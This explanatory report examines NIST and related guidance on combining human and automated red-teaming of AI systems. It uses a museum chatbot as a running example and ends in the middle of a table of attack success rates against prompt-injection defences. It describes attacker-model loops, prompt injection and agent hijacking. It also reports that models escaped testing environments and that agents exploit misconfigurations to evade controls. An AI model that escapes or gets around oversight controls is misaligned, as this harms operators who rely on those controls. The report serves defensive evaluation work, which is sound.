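# NIST guidance on combining automated and manual red-teaming of AI systems

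## What are manual and automated red-teaming, and what is NIST's part in them?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it in a structured way so that its developers can fix its flaws or judge its risks. In manual red-teaming, people devise and carry out the attacks, with or without simple tools. In automated red-teaming, software, often another AI model, generates and carries out the attacks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview of red-teaming for large language models, describes attacks that come from people, from machines and from both together.

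The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has built an automated red-teaming system and helped analyse a large public contest among human attackers. It has also written guidelines that mention red-teaming, but as of November 2026 it appears to have published nothing devoted to combining automated and manual red-teaming.

The AI evaluation guidelines that NIST listed for its outside advisory committee in March 2026 dealt with automated evaluations, statistical models and monitoring after release, with guidelines on the security of AI agents still to come (NIST, 2026). NIST's list of AI news, as of mid-November 2026, has no item on combining manual and automated red-teaming either. The nearest thing is a single recommendation in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence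 Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions. The three agencies advise developers to use both people and AI systems to red-team the controls on such agents, and they leave AI-led red-teaming around critical systems to future work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a newer draft open for comment since 9 November 2026, sets out a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations as a common vocabulary for later practice guides.

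### The definition

NIST took its definition of red-teaming from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), a draft guideline also known as NIST AI 800-1, keeps the order's wording in its glossary and defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The testing often takes place under controlled conditions and with the help of the system's developers. Dedicated "red teams" do most of this work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks of misuse.

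This broad definition covers both a chatbot that insults its users and a model that could help a criminal. It does not require the red team to consist of people, and it includes no test of whether an exercise was good enough.

Red-teaming practice also varied widely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports on a workshop the university held in February 2024 to help NIST write red-teaming guidelines. At the workshop, Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university, presented her group's study of six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. The testers included subject experts, random samples of community members and language models. Some organisations ran one round, while others ran several and used early results to choose what to examine next. The goals were often as broad as "risks to national security"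 or simply harmful behaviour. Heidari's group suspected that organisers kept the goals vague to encourage wide exploration, but vague goals can also push testers towards whatever is easiest to explore.

### Threat model, judge and attack success rate

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for visitors and has told it never to reveal the answer to the weekly children's quiz. The museum wants to test how well the chatbot keeps the answer secret. The chatbot is the target, meaning the system under test, in a stated version and with stated safeguards.

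Red-teaming first needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what resources and access, and for what purpose. For the museum's chatbot, the likely attacker is a child who wants the answer and has a phone, ten minutes and no access beyond the public chat window. A rival museum with a hired programmer and a month to work would call for a different threat model, and a chatbot that resists the child might well fail against the programmer.

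The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the answer is "otter". A simple program could search each reply for that word, but it would miss a reply that describes the animal without naming it and wrongly count one that directs a visitor to the otter display. Purpura and colleagues find that keyword judges in general are easy to control but don't account for meaning. Trained classifiers do better, though they need examples of the harm in question and are less reliable on new harms. Many testers now use a language model as the judge because it takes little effort to set up. A person can also judge, which is slow but would probably be the best choice for a children's quiz.

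The attack success rate is then the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reached its goal. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose the museum tests 20 quiz questions with 10 attempts on each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 6 of the questions. The rate is 5% if the museum counts attempts (10 of 200) and 30% if it counts questions that leaked at least once (6 of 20). Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only "the attack success rate" cannot tell which one the museum has reported.

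### How a human exercise runs

A manual exercise starts with a brief. Heidari proposed that, before the attacks begin, organisers decide whether the target is a model alone or the whole system around it, which version and safeguards they are testing, what the threat model is, which vulnerability they are looking for, and how they will recognise success. For the museum, the target might be the current version of the chatbot that visitors use, with its usual filter on.

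The organisers then choose the team. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises choosing people for their ability to succeed at the task, considering their expertise, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives and any incentives that conflict with the goal. The museum's own web staff would be a poor choice because they lack that independence. A teacher, a few twelve-year-olds and an outside security tester would be a better team.

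Each tester sends an input, reads the reply, forms an idea of why the input failed or only partly worked, and tries something else. The organisers set the time, access, permitted methods, and any AI tools that support the work. They also give the instructions, which Heidari warned can frame what testers look for. For example, a team told to "try to get the answer by asking nicely" will probably learn little about other approaches.

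Test conditions also affect how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is safe. If testers fail after an afternoon, that is little reassurance against an attacker who has a year. The Safety Institute therefore recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and compensating for any shortfall. Organisers can do this by giving the team more access to the model or dividing a hard task into parts. They should also tell the team at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn.

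Under the draft, the report that ends the exercise should describe the risk addressed, the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. It should then summarise the results, including the team's own interpretation of what happened. Heidari added questions about who may read the report, who can verify it, and whether a "blue team" of defenders will follow up with fixes. The six industry exercises show why these questions matter. Some organisations published examples of risky behaviour while others withheld findings as too sensitive, and details of the fixes were often missing.

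### How the automated loop runs

Most automated attacks that use language models share one design, which Purpura and colleagues describe as a loop of generation, evaluation and adaptation. An attacker model generates an input and sends it to the target, which responds. A judge, often another language model, evaluates the exchange and sends feedback to the attacker model, which revises its input. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the attempt budget (the number of tries, time or money an attacker may spend) runs out.

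In the museum example, the judge might give 0 to a flat refusal, 3 to a reply that reveals the first letter and 10 to the full answer. A score of 3 is useful even though the attack failed, because the attacker model can build on the input that produced it. A yes-or-no verdict would give the attacker model much less information.

People still choose the goal, write the attacker model's instructions, pick the judge and set the budget, and any mistakes they make affect the loop's results. Choosing the judge takes the most care. If the museum used its keyword program as the judge, the loop could settle on inputs that make the chatbot mention the otter display, and it would report these as successes even though none of the replies gave a child the answer. A human tester would notice the error after one or two replies.

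The basic loop has many variants. Some systems restart from the same seed input and track only their previous attempts, while others hold a conversation with the target and use its earlier responses. Purpura and colleagues also describe systems, including MART and APRT, in which the target adapts its defences as the attacker adapts its attacks. These systems both test the target and train it to be safer. Because the target changes during the process, a success rate measured partway through applies only to an intermediate version that no one will use.

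### The forms in between

Manual and automated red-teaming are the ends of a range. One way to order the forms of red-teaming along it is by who or what chooses the next input after the target responds.

| Form | Source of the inputs | What happens after the target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | A list that people or software wrote beforehand | The next prompt on the list follows, whatever the answer |
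| Automated search | A program that varies existing inputs | The program keeps the variants that score best and varies them again |
| Attacker model | A language model that composes inputs | The model rewrites its input in the light of the judge's score |
| People using automated tools | People and software together | A person decides, with software to suggest, send or sort attacks |
| People alone | Human testers | A person reads the answer and decides what to try |

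The order is not a ranking by strength, because a search with a large budget may well break a target that a tired volunteer could not.

NIST's own Automated Red-Teaming (ART) system is near the search end. NIST's AI centre built it using an evolutionary search algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the better ones and produces new variants from them. The centre uses ART to measure how much optimisation effort an attacker needs to exploit different models, much as engineers rate a safe by how long a burglar would need to open it. This differs from measuring how often attacks succeed with a fixed amount of effort.

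People and software can divide red-teaming work in different ways. In AART, a framework that Purpura and colleagues discuss, software generates attacks and people pick the relevant ones or discard those unlikely to succeed. Other tools help people carry out their own attacks faster. An industry panellist at the Carnegie Mellon workshop presented one of these, the open-source Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT). When a person and a tool work together, the success rate reflects both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

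A combined exercise is a planned evaluation that uses both manual and automated red-teaming on the same system. One tester with a sophisticated tool does not qualify. The museum would be running a combined exercise if it had a human team and an attacker model test the same version of its chatbot and planned from the outset what to do with both sets of results.

### Red-teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of tasks that does not adapt to the model's answers. The Safety Institute's draft gives question-and-answer tests with static prompts as the simplest kind, and its examples include well-known public tests for AI models. Every model gets the same questions, so anyone can repeat a benchmark and compare the scores. Red-teaming, by contrast, is a search for failures that adapts to earlier results.

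Testing with a fixed set of attack prompts can be classed as red-teaming or as a benchmark evaluation, depending on the definition. Purpura and colleagues include sending a stored collection of malicious prompts to a target one by one as a red-teaming pipeline. Under the stricter usage, this is a benchmark evaluation, even if skilled red-teamers wrote every prompt, because the prompts don't change in response to the target's behavior.

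The stricter usage is better for judging security. NIST told its advisers that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A developer can make a model resist every prompt on a published list without fixing the underlying weakness. NIST also says, in its account of red-teaming competitions, that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. Its AI centre worked with the company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers to analyse data from a large public competition in which human red-teamers attacked real models. A good benchmark score usefully shows that the target withstood the prompts in the benchmark, but it is only weak evidence that the target will withstand new attacks.

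### NIST's mandate and its voluntary status

NIST is a part of the Commerce Department that advances measurement science, standards and technology, according to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with it. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot order a company to red-team a model or fine one that refuses. The Safety Institute presented AI 800-1 as "voluntary guidelines". Any duty to test must come from elsewhere, such as a statute or a contract.

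For a little over a year, NIST nonetheless had an explicit red-teaming task. Section 4.1(a)(ii) of President Biden's 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests, especially of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order made an exception for AI components of national security systems. In February 2024, the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations that was to help NIST with the red-teaming guidelines, among other things. NIST also heard early about combining people and machines. That same month, experts at the Carnegie Mellon workshop agreed that future red-teaming should explore collaboration between humans and AI.

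NIST responded to the mandate mostly with work on topics other than red-teaming. In its own account of that response, it lists the first draft of AI 800-1, from July 2024, which includes red-teaming as one practice among many. It also lists Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and ARIA, a programme for testing AI with attention to its effects on people and society. The list includes no guideline on red-teaming alone.

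President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the mandate. The second draft of AI 800-1, published earlier that month, cites the order as one basis for the work, alongside the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force. The order's definition of red-teaming remains in the draft guideline, but the guideline no longer has a presidential instruction supporting it.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, now directs much of NIST's work. It recommends more than 90 federal actions, and by NIST's count more than 25 of them name the agency. These include supporting the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, building evaluations related to national security, and publishing guidelines that federal agencies can use to test AI systems themselves. None of the actions that NIST quoted to its advisers mentions red-teaming, which NIST classes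 as measurement science. It puts both the ART system and the centre's tests of agent hijacking in that category. In agent hijacking, hidden instructions in data that an AI agent reads turn it away from its user's task.

The centre that does this work was called the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. A week before the announcement, Lutnick told an awards ceremony that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He wanted the centre to be a place where someone could voluntarily find out whether a model was safe.

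The centre took its third name after President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. The order's text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but they need not alter historical documents. ExecutiveGov reported that by October the centre was issuing guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older NIST publications on AI and newer ones on SI thus concern the same technology.

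The centre's work with industry has remained voluntary through each change of name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists helping industry to develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks. The agreements are directly relevant to red-teaming because those that NIST described in March 2026 let the centre examine models before and after release. Developers also waived their terms of service so that the centre's staff could probe for security flaws and try to get around safeguards.

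## What does NIST's existing guidance say about combining them?

NIST published four documents between July 2024 and October 2026 that are relevant to combining manual and automated red-teaming. Two of them discuss people and AI systems red-teaming together. Of the other two, a draft on misuse covers only human red teams, and a draft on benchmarks covers only automated tests that don't adapt to the target. Together, the four documents don't give developers enough guidance to plan a combined exercise.

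### AI 600-1 and its four kinds of red-teaming

NIST published the final version of AI 600-1, the *Generative AI Profile*, in July 2024. It had asked for comments on a draft in April, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *New NIST Guidance Focuses on Global Engagement for AI Standards* (2024). The profile is a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI, and covers the risks particular to generative AI and the actions organisations can take against them.

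In an appendix, NIST lists red-teaming with focus groups, user surveys and field tests as ways to learn about a system from people outside the development team. This is probably why NIST says more about who the testers are than about their tools. It says the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. It also wants teams that are diverse in demographics and discipline, because people will use the system in many contexts. The advice covers red-teaming before release, although NIST notes that organisations can also red-team a system after release.

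NIST then lists four kinds of red-teaming and leaves the choice to the use case:

- **General public:** ordinary people who would use the system or encounter its outputs do the testing. They may get instructions and materials from the organisers, and NIST thinks this kind can work better with large groups.
- **Expert:** specialists test the system in their own field, such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity.
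- **Combination:** experts and members of the public both take part, which helps when specialists are hard to recruit. The experts might correct or check prompts that the public wrote, and NIST says this may widen coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible attacks the test explores.
- **Human/AI:** generative AI works with a human team, whose members may or may not be specialists.

NIST's advice on combining people with automation is all in three sentences under "Human/AI". After defining the term, NIST says that AI-led red-teaming can be more cost-effective than human red-teamers alone, and that human-led and AI-led red-teaming may be better suited to eliciting different types of harm. NIST's separate label "combination" refers to two groups of people and involves no software.

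The definition would cover a single tester who uses a language model to reword prompts. It would also cover a human team and an attacker model that test the same chatbot under a joint plan, which is the only one of the two that is a combined exercise. NIST also has no category for software that attacks without a human team. If the museum left an attacker model running overnight, it could call this "Human/AI" only because people had set it up.

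The claim about cost depends on whether the organiser measures cost per successful attack or per weakness found. Suppose the museum spends $300 on an attacker model that extracts quiz answers 30 times, always through the same weakness, and $600 on human testers who succeed four times, each through a different weakness. The model costs $10 per success and the testers cost $150, but per weakness found the model costs $300 and the testers still cost $150. NIST doesn't say which measure it means, and it gives no figures.

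The remark about different types of harm is the most useful of the three sentences because it gives a reason to use both methods. If people and software find different harms, neither can replace the other, even if one becomes much cheaper. But NIST doesn't name any harms that either method is better at finding, so its guidance gives the organiser no basis for dividing the work.

Two other pieces of advice in the appendix would apply to a combined exercise. The first is that experts can check the public's prompts, and they could check an attacker model's prompts in the same way. The second is that organisations should analyse red-teaming results further before using them in policy and risk management. NIST doesn't describe that analysis, which would be harder when people and software have produced separate sets of results under different conditions.

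### The unpublished exercise at CAMLIS

In October 2024, three months after NIST released AI 600-1, researchers tried it out on real systems at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes the exercise, which NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. The exercise was part of the ARIA programme, whose pilot evaluation combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing (NIST, 2025).

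Teams of AI researchers spent two days attacking four kinds of product:

- Llama, Meta's open-source language model
- Anote, a platform for developing and refining AI models
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, a company that Cisco has since bought
- Synthesia's tool for generating AI avatars

Representatives of all four organisations took part. The teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by giving false information or exposing private data.

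That number shows that skilled people can find many flaws in two days. It can't be turned into an attack success rate because MPost doesn't report how many attempts the teams made or how they decided which methods counted as different. MPost also doesn't mention any automated attackers, so the exercise offers no comparison between people and software.

The participants used AI 600-1 for its list of risks, such as false information, privacy breaches and users' emotional dependence on a system. As far as MPost's account shows, they did not compare the four kinds of red-teaming it describes. They found some parts of the framework more applicable than others, and some risk categories too unclear to use in practice. Unclear categories are a particular problem for combined exercises. If human testers can't tell which category a failure belongs to, an AI judge with the same list will probably struggle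 too, and the organiser can't reliably check whether people and software found the same harms.

NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. According to MPost, it was one of several AI documents that NIST withheld because they might conflict with the new administration's policy. One participant, speaking anonymously, thought politics had probably played a part, while others pointed to a growing focus on extreme risks such as weapons of mass destruction. MPost gives no explanation from NIST itself, so the reason remains uncertain.

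Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral candidate at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the CAMLIS exercise, said that publishing the report might have helped clarify how the framework works in real tests. Companies have AI 600-1 but not the report on what went wrong when people used it. Its parent framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, may also change, because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, among other subjects. The plan also asked several agencies, including NIST, to organise an AI hackathon to test systems for security vulnerabilities and other properties, which is close to what the CAMLIS teams had already done.

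### AI 800-1 and the order of tests

The definition of red-teaming above comes from AI 800-1, NIST's draft guideline on misuse. NIST released the second version of the draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology policy, records that the second consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final version. NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft since then.

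Its subject is narrower than AI 600-1's. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it about people who deliberately misuse large general-purpose models to threaten public safety, for instance by developing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. It doesn't cover accidental harms. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover the museum's quiz either, although the same reasoning applies.

Practice 4.1 is the closest the draft comes to a rule for ordering automated and human work. It concerns what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers start with automated or other inexpensive tests on tasks related to real-world harm. Poor performance on these tests is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, the developer should pay for more precise measurements.

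The rule makes sense because a cheap test can be easier than the misuse it represents. In an appendix on measurement, the Institute gives the example of asking a model to find security flaws in short pieces of code. A model that fails this test is unlikely to find such flaws in realistic software, where the task is much harder. The Institute warns that cheap tests may also suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm, but the costlier round of measurement should catch these false alarms.

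The Institute doesn't turn this into a general rule that red-teaming should start with software and use people only where the software finds something. That logic fails for safeguards. Suppose the museum had never given its chatbot the quiz answers and wanted to know whether it could work them out. If the chatbot, with no restrictions on it, failed a set of easier animal riddles, the museum could be fairly confident that it would fail the real quiz. But if the chatbot does hold the answers and a simple automated attack fails to extract them, the museum has learnt only that a weak attack failed, and a determined visitor might still succeed.

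A simple attack that succeeds is much more informative than one that fails, since it proves that someone can get past the safeguard. By contrast, a developer learns most from a simple capability test when the model fails it. A developer who applied Practice 4.1 to safeguards would therefore stop testing too early, after a simple attack had failed.

For capability tests, the Institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can out of the model by adjusting prompts, adding software or training it further. If a real attacker could put in more work than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that gap when they interpret the results.

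### AI 800-1 and human red teams

In Practice 4.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks whether an adequately resourced red team can get around the safeguards. The team should have a clearly defined task, incentives to complete it, and a measure of success. If the real harm is too dangerous to attempt, the team can work on a substitute, which must be at least as easy. Otherwise the team might fail because the substitute is harder, and the developer would wrongly credit the safeguards.

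The Institute also recommends varying the test conditions. A red team might attack the model without safeguards, then with them, and then inside a finished product. The team's access might range from an ordinary programming interface to the model's code and parameters, and the developer should find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the developer adds safeguards in response to a risk, it should consider red-teaming again with them. The Institute suggests protecting testers from legal trouble, for instance by waiving the terms of service.

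None of this advice mentions automated attacks. Some of it applies only to human testers, who may need legal protection and whose careers might suffer if they embarrass the developer. The measure of success, the levels of access and the repeated tests with and without safeguards would work equally well for software, so an organiser could apply them to both halves of a combined exercise.

The draft arguably also calls for automation indirectly. The Institute wants developers to compensate wherever the red team falls short of a relevant attacker. In the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, it suggests assessing how well different attackers can use AI models, including whether they can develop their own tools and circumvent safeguards. An attacker who can build tools can presumably automate attacks, so a red team working by hand would fall short, and the developer should compensate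 by giving the team automated tools or adding an automated attack. By the same reasoning, developers may need neither if the relevant attacker is a lone person with little expertise. This reading fits the text, but the Institute never draws the conclusion, and many developers will probably read Practice 4.2 as advice about people alone.

In the draft's appendix on measurement, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also describes tests of a "Human + AI system", or uplift studies. A person uses the model as an assistant on a task, such as solving a cybersecurity challenge, and the evaluators measure how much the two achieve together. The AI is the system under test in these studies, so the passage is not advice on combined red-teaming, where an AI may also be one of the attackers.

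Still, the Institute makes a point about uplift studies that applies to attackers as well. It says there is no simple way to divide many tasks between the AI and the person, so only a test of the two together gives a directly meaningful result. If the same is true of attacks, an exercise in which the human team and the attacker model never exchange findings may underestimate what a person with an attacker model could do. The museum's testers might get further if they could finish the attacker model's near misses by hand.

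The Institute allows either an expert or an AI system with a written rubric to grade a model's answers, but it cautions that automated grading can introduce further error. It gives this advice for capability tests and doesn't say how often people should check an AI judge. It is more definite about monitoring after release, where it suggests using cheap automated methods to scan for misuse and having people confirm the findings. A combined exercise could sort suspected successes the same way. The draft doesn't distinguish between human and automated results in its list of what to document or in its "margin of safety", a buffer for what real attackers may manage beyond the tests.

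### AI 800-2 and automated benchmarks

A year later the centre, by then called CAISI, turned to automation. In a NIST notice of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on the initial public draft of AI 800-2. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and it is unclear whether NIST has since finalised the draft.

AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. Its advice has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The notice does not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing.

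"Automated" here therefore doesn't imply an attacker that adapts, though it does in automated red-teaming. If the museum sent its chatbot the same 200 attack prompts every night and counted the leaks, it could use AI 800-2 as a guide. If an attacker model rewrote its prompts after each refusal, the museum would need advice on matters that don't arise with a fixed list, such as which attacker model to use and how many attempts to allow it.

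Developers might rely on NIST's existing guidance even though it doesn't give them what they need. NIST describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. These are also the organisations most likely to skip a human red team. Security benchmarks often overestimate resistance to adaptive attackers, so a company that relied on one alone could easily think its safeguards are stronger than they are. NIST does caution in the notice that such evaluations can't meet every evaluation objective.

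CAISI also asked the public when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. The organiser of a combined exercise faces a similar question. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the replies. It also expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. The notice doesn't name any, but automated red-teaming would be an obvious candidate.

### The October 2026 Key Practices

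NIST's first recommendation to use both people and AI systems came in guidance on a different problem, the control of AI agents. NIST published that guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October 2026. Its ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies issued them as version 1.0 rather than as a draft. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

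The agencies want to prevent what they call an SI (super intelligence) control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The red team therefore targets the controls around the agent, such as limits on its network access. AI 800-1, by contrast, mainly addresses people who misuse a model.

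The Vanguard USA quotes the agencies as recommending that operators "test and red-team SI control measures with humans and SI systems before ...". The agencies also recommend using both to red-team monitors, the tools that watch an agent for unexpected activity. National Law Review adds that operators should treat the model outputs that a monitor reads as possible carriers of attacks on the monitor.

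Realism is a likely reason operators need both, though the quoted lines don't include one. The adversary in a control incident is an AI agent, so another capable AI system is probably the closest stand-in for it. According to National Law Review, the agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. NIST noted in AI 600-1 that AI-led red-teaming can cost less than human red-teamers alone. For testing agent controls, even an expensive AI red-teamer might be worth having, because human testers may not attack the controls the way an agent would.

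According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance recommends that operators use SI systems for red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This is presumably because a red-teaming agent is itself capable, and its operator has told it to look for ways around controls. The guidance followed a summer in which several leading AI companies said their models had escaped from testing environments, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site that The Vanguard USA cites.

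Suppose the museum replaces its chatbot with an agent that can send emails, edit the events calendar and unlock the doors for evening tours. The museum could let an AI system attack the agent's controls in an isolated copy with simulated doors. Only people should test the controls in the live building, because a mistake by an AI system there might leave the doors open all night or lock visitors in.

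This is the only rule in the four documents on when to leave AI out of red-teaming. It assigns work by how much damage a mistake could do, regardless of which method finds more flaws. The rule is sensible, but it may leave only human testers for the systems where failure would be most serious, even though the adversary is an AI agent. Using AI to test an isolated copy of the system would reduce this problem, and the agencies already advise operators to use single-use infrastructure where possible and to restrict network access to an approved list. However, a copy may lack a misconfiguration that an agent could exploit in the live system.

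The recommendation also doesn't cover every attack on an agent. National Law Review explains that the agencies treat actions resulting from prompt injection, the kind of attack behind agent hijacking, as instructed by an adversary, so such an attack is not the primary cause of a control incident. An operator who wants to know whether outsiders could hijack its agent needs other guidance on combining manual and automated testing.

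The agencies are more specific about using people and AI together in investigations after an incident. They recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. They give this advice only for such investigations, but the same arrangement would suit judging red-team results, since a judge from the same family as the target might share its blind spots.

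The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal or compliance guidance. National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for deciding whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If courts or insurers use them that way, a company that tested its agents' controls with people alone might have to explain why it didn't also use AI systems.

### The four documents side by side

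The recommendation to use both people and AI applies to the controls on agents. A company testing whether its chatbot will refuse dangerous requests has only the three sentences in AI 600-1 on combining the two. It can add the advice on human teams from AI 800-1 and on fixed tests from AI 800-2, but two of these three documents may still be drafts, and NIST didn't write them as parts of a common method.

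| Document | Status | On people | On automation | On the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Final, voluntary | Public testers, experts or a mix of both; the team's expertise and diversity matter | AI-led red-teaming can cost less than human red-teamers alone | "Human/AI" is one of four kinds; each method may suit different harms, which NIST doesn't name |
| AI 800-1 (January 2025) | Second public draft; no final version found | Detailed advice on the red team's task, skills, resources and access | Cheap automated tests first, for capabilities only; a warning about errors in automated grading | No advice on combining them to test safeguards |
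| AI 800-2 (January 2026) | Initial public draft; comments closed in March 2026, later status unclear | No advice on human red teams in NIST's notice | Practices for fixed benchmarks that software runs | An open question to the public about when benchmarks are more useful than other evaluations |
| Key Practices (October 2026) | Version 1.0, voluntary | People should red-team agents' controls and monitors | AI systems should do so too, but only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems | Use both before deploying controls; the published accounts give no method for dividing the work or comparing results |

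## What does each method find that the other misses?

NIST suggested in AI 600-1 that people and AI systems may be better at eliciting different types of harm, but it didn't name any. In research from 2025, people broke some targets that an automated search could not, while software did better where persistence helped. By mid-2026 OpenAI had reported an attacker model that beat people at prompt injection, so some of the older results are out of date. Most of this research counts successful attacks, and very little of it records which weaknesses only one method found.

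### Persistence

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a free online platform where people practise breaking AI systems. Its authors work for Dreadnode, which developed the platform. Over 400 days ending in March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, a chatbot has a secret that it is instructed not to reveal. Users could type into a web page or connect their own program.

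Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is all of one person's attempts at one challenge. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues had to work out from the records who had used automation. They grouped attempts into sessions, ending a session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. They first labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and those with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped label the less obvious cases. They classified 868 of the 19,823 sessions as automated, but concede that they probably mislabelled some people who typed at a regular pace.

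In 187 of the automated group's 347 cases, the user also had manual sessions on the same challenge. These hybrid cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and software carry it out, but their figures don't show that a mix works best. The hybrid cases may have done worse because many users wrote a program only after failing to solve the challenge by hand.

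Users chose their own method, so the records can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of user skill and challenge difficulty. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled to begin with, which would make automation look better than it is. Users also had more reason to automate hard challenges, which would make it look worse.

Automated sessions also involved many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8 for manual ones. The first figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for automated and manual sessions combined. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged roughly 70 attempts. Even then, part of automation's advantage comes from making more attempts. One program failed 613 times on a challenge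 before it succeeded.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues think it does best at systematic exploration and pattern matching, while people do better where a task needs a creative leap. The strongest case for automation is deeptweak, a challenge that required fine adjustments to a prompt. Nine of the about 16 users who automated it succeeded, while none of the about 17 who worked by hand did.

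The evidence for matching methods to types of task is weaker. Two challenges, librarian and popcorn, involved a chatbot connected to a database. People working by hand did better on librarian (41% against 25%), and automation did better on popcorn (50% against 0%). But only about four people automated librarian, and about four tried popcorn by hand. Also, most of the targets were models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that were already old when the study ended.

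### Where a crowd beat a search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences for language models. Some guard against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get content the model should refuse to give, and others against prompt injection.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated attack. One adjusts text using the target model's internal calculations. Another trains an attacker model by rewarding successful attacks. The third, an evolutionary search like NIST's ART system, uses a language model to propose variants. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

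| Defence | How it works | Automated attacks: share of test cases broken | People: share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks out trusted text | Over 95% | 0.4% to 43.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% | 0.2% to 12.0% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% | Not tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | 100% | Not tested |
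| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | 100% | Not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% | No separate figure |
| Protect AI | Filters out suspicious text | About 90% | 0.0% to 32.5% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Over 90% | 1.0% to 23.8% |
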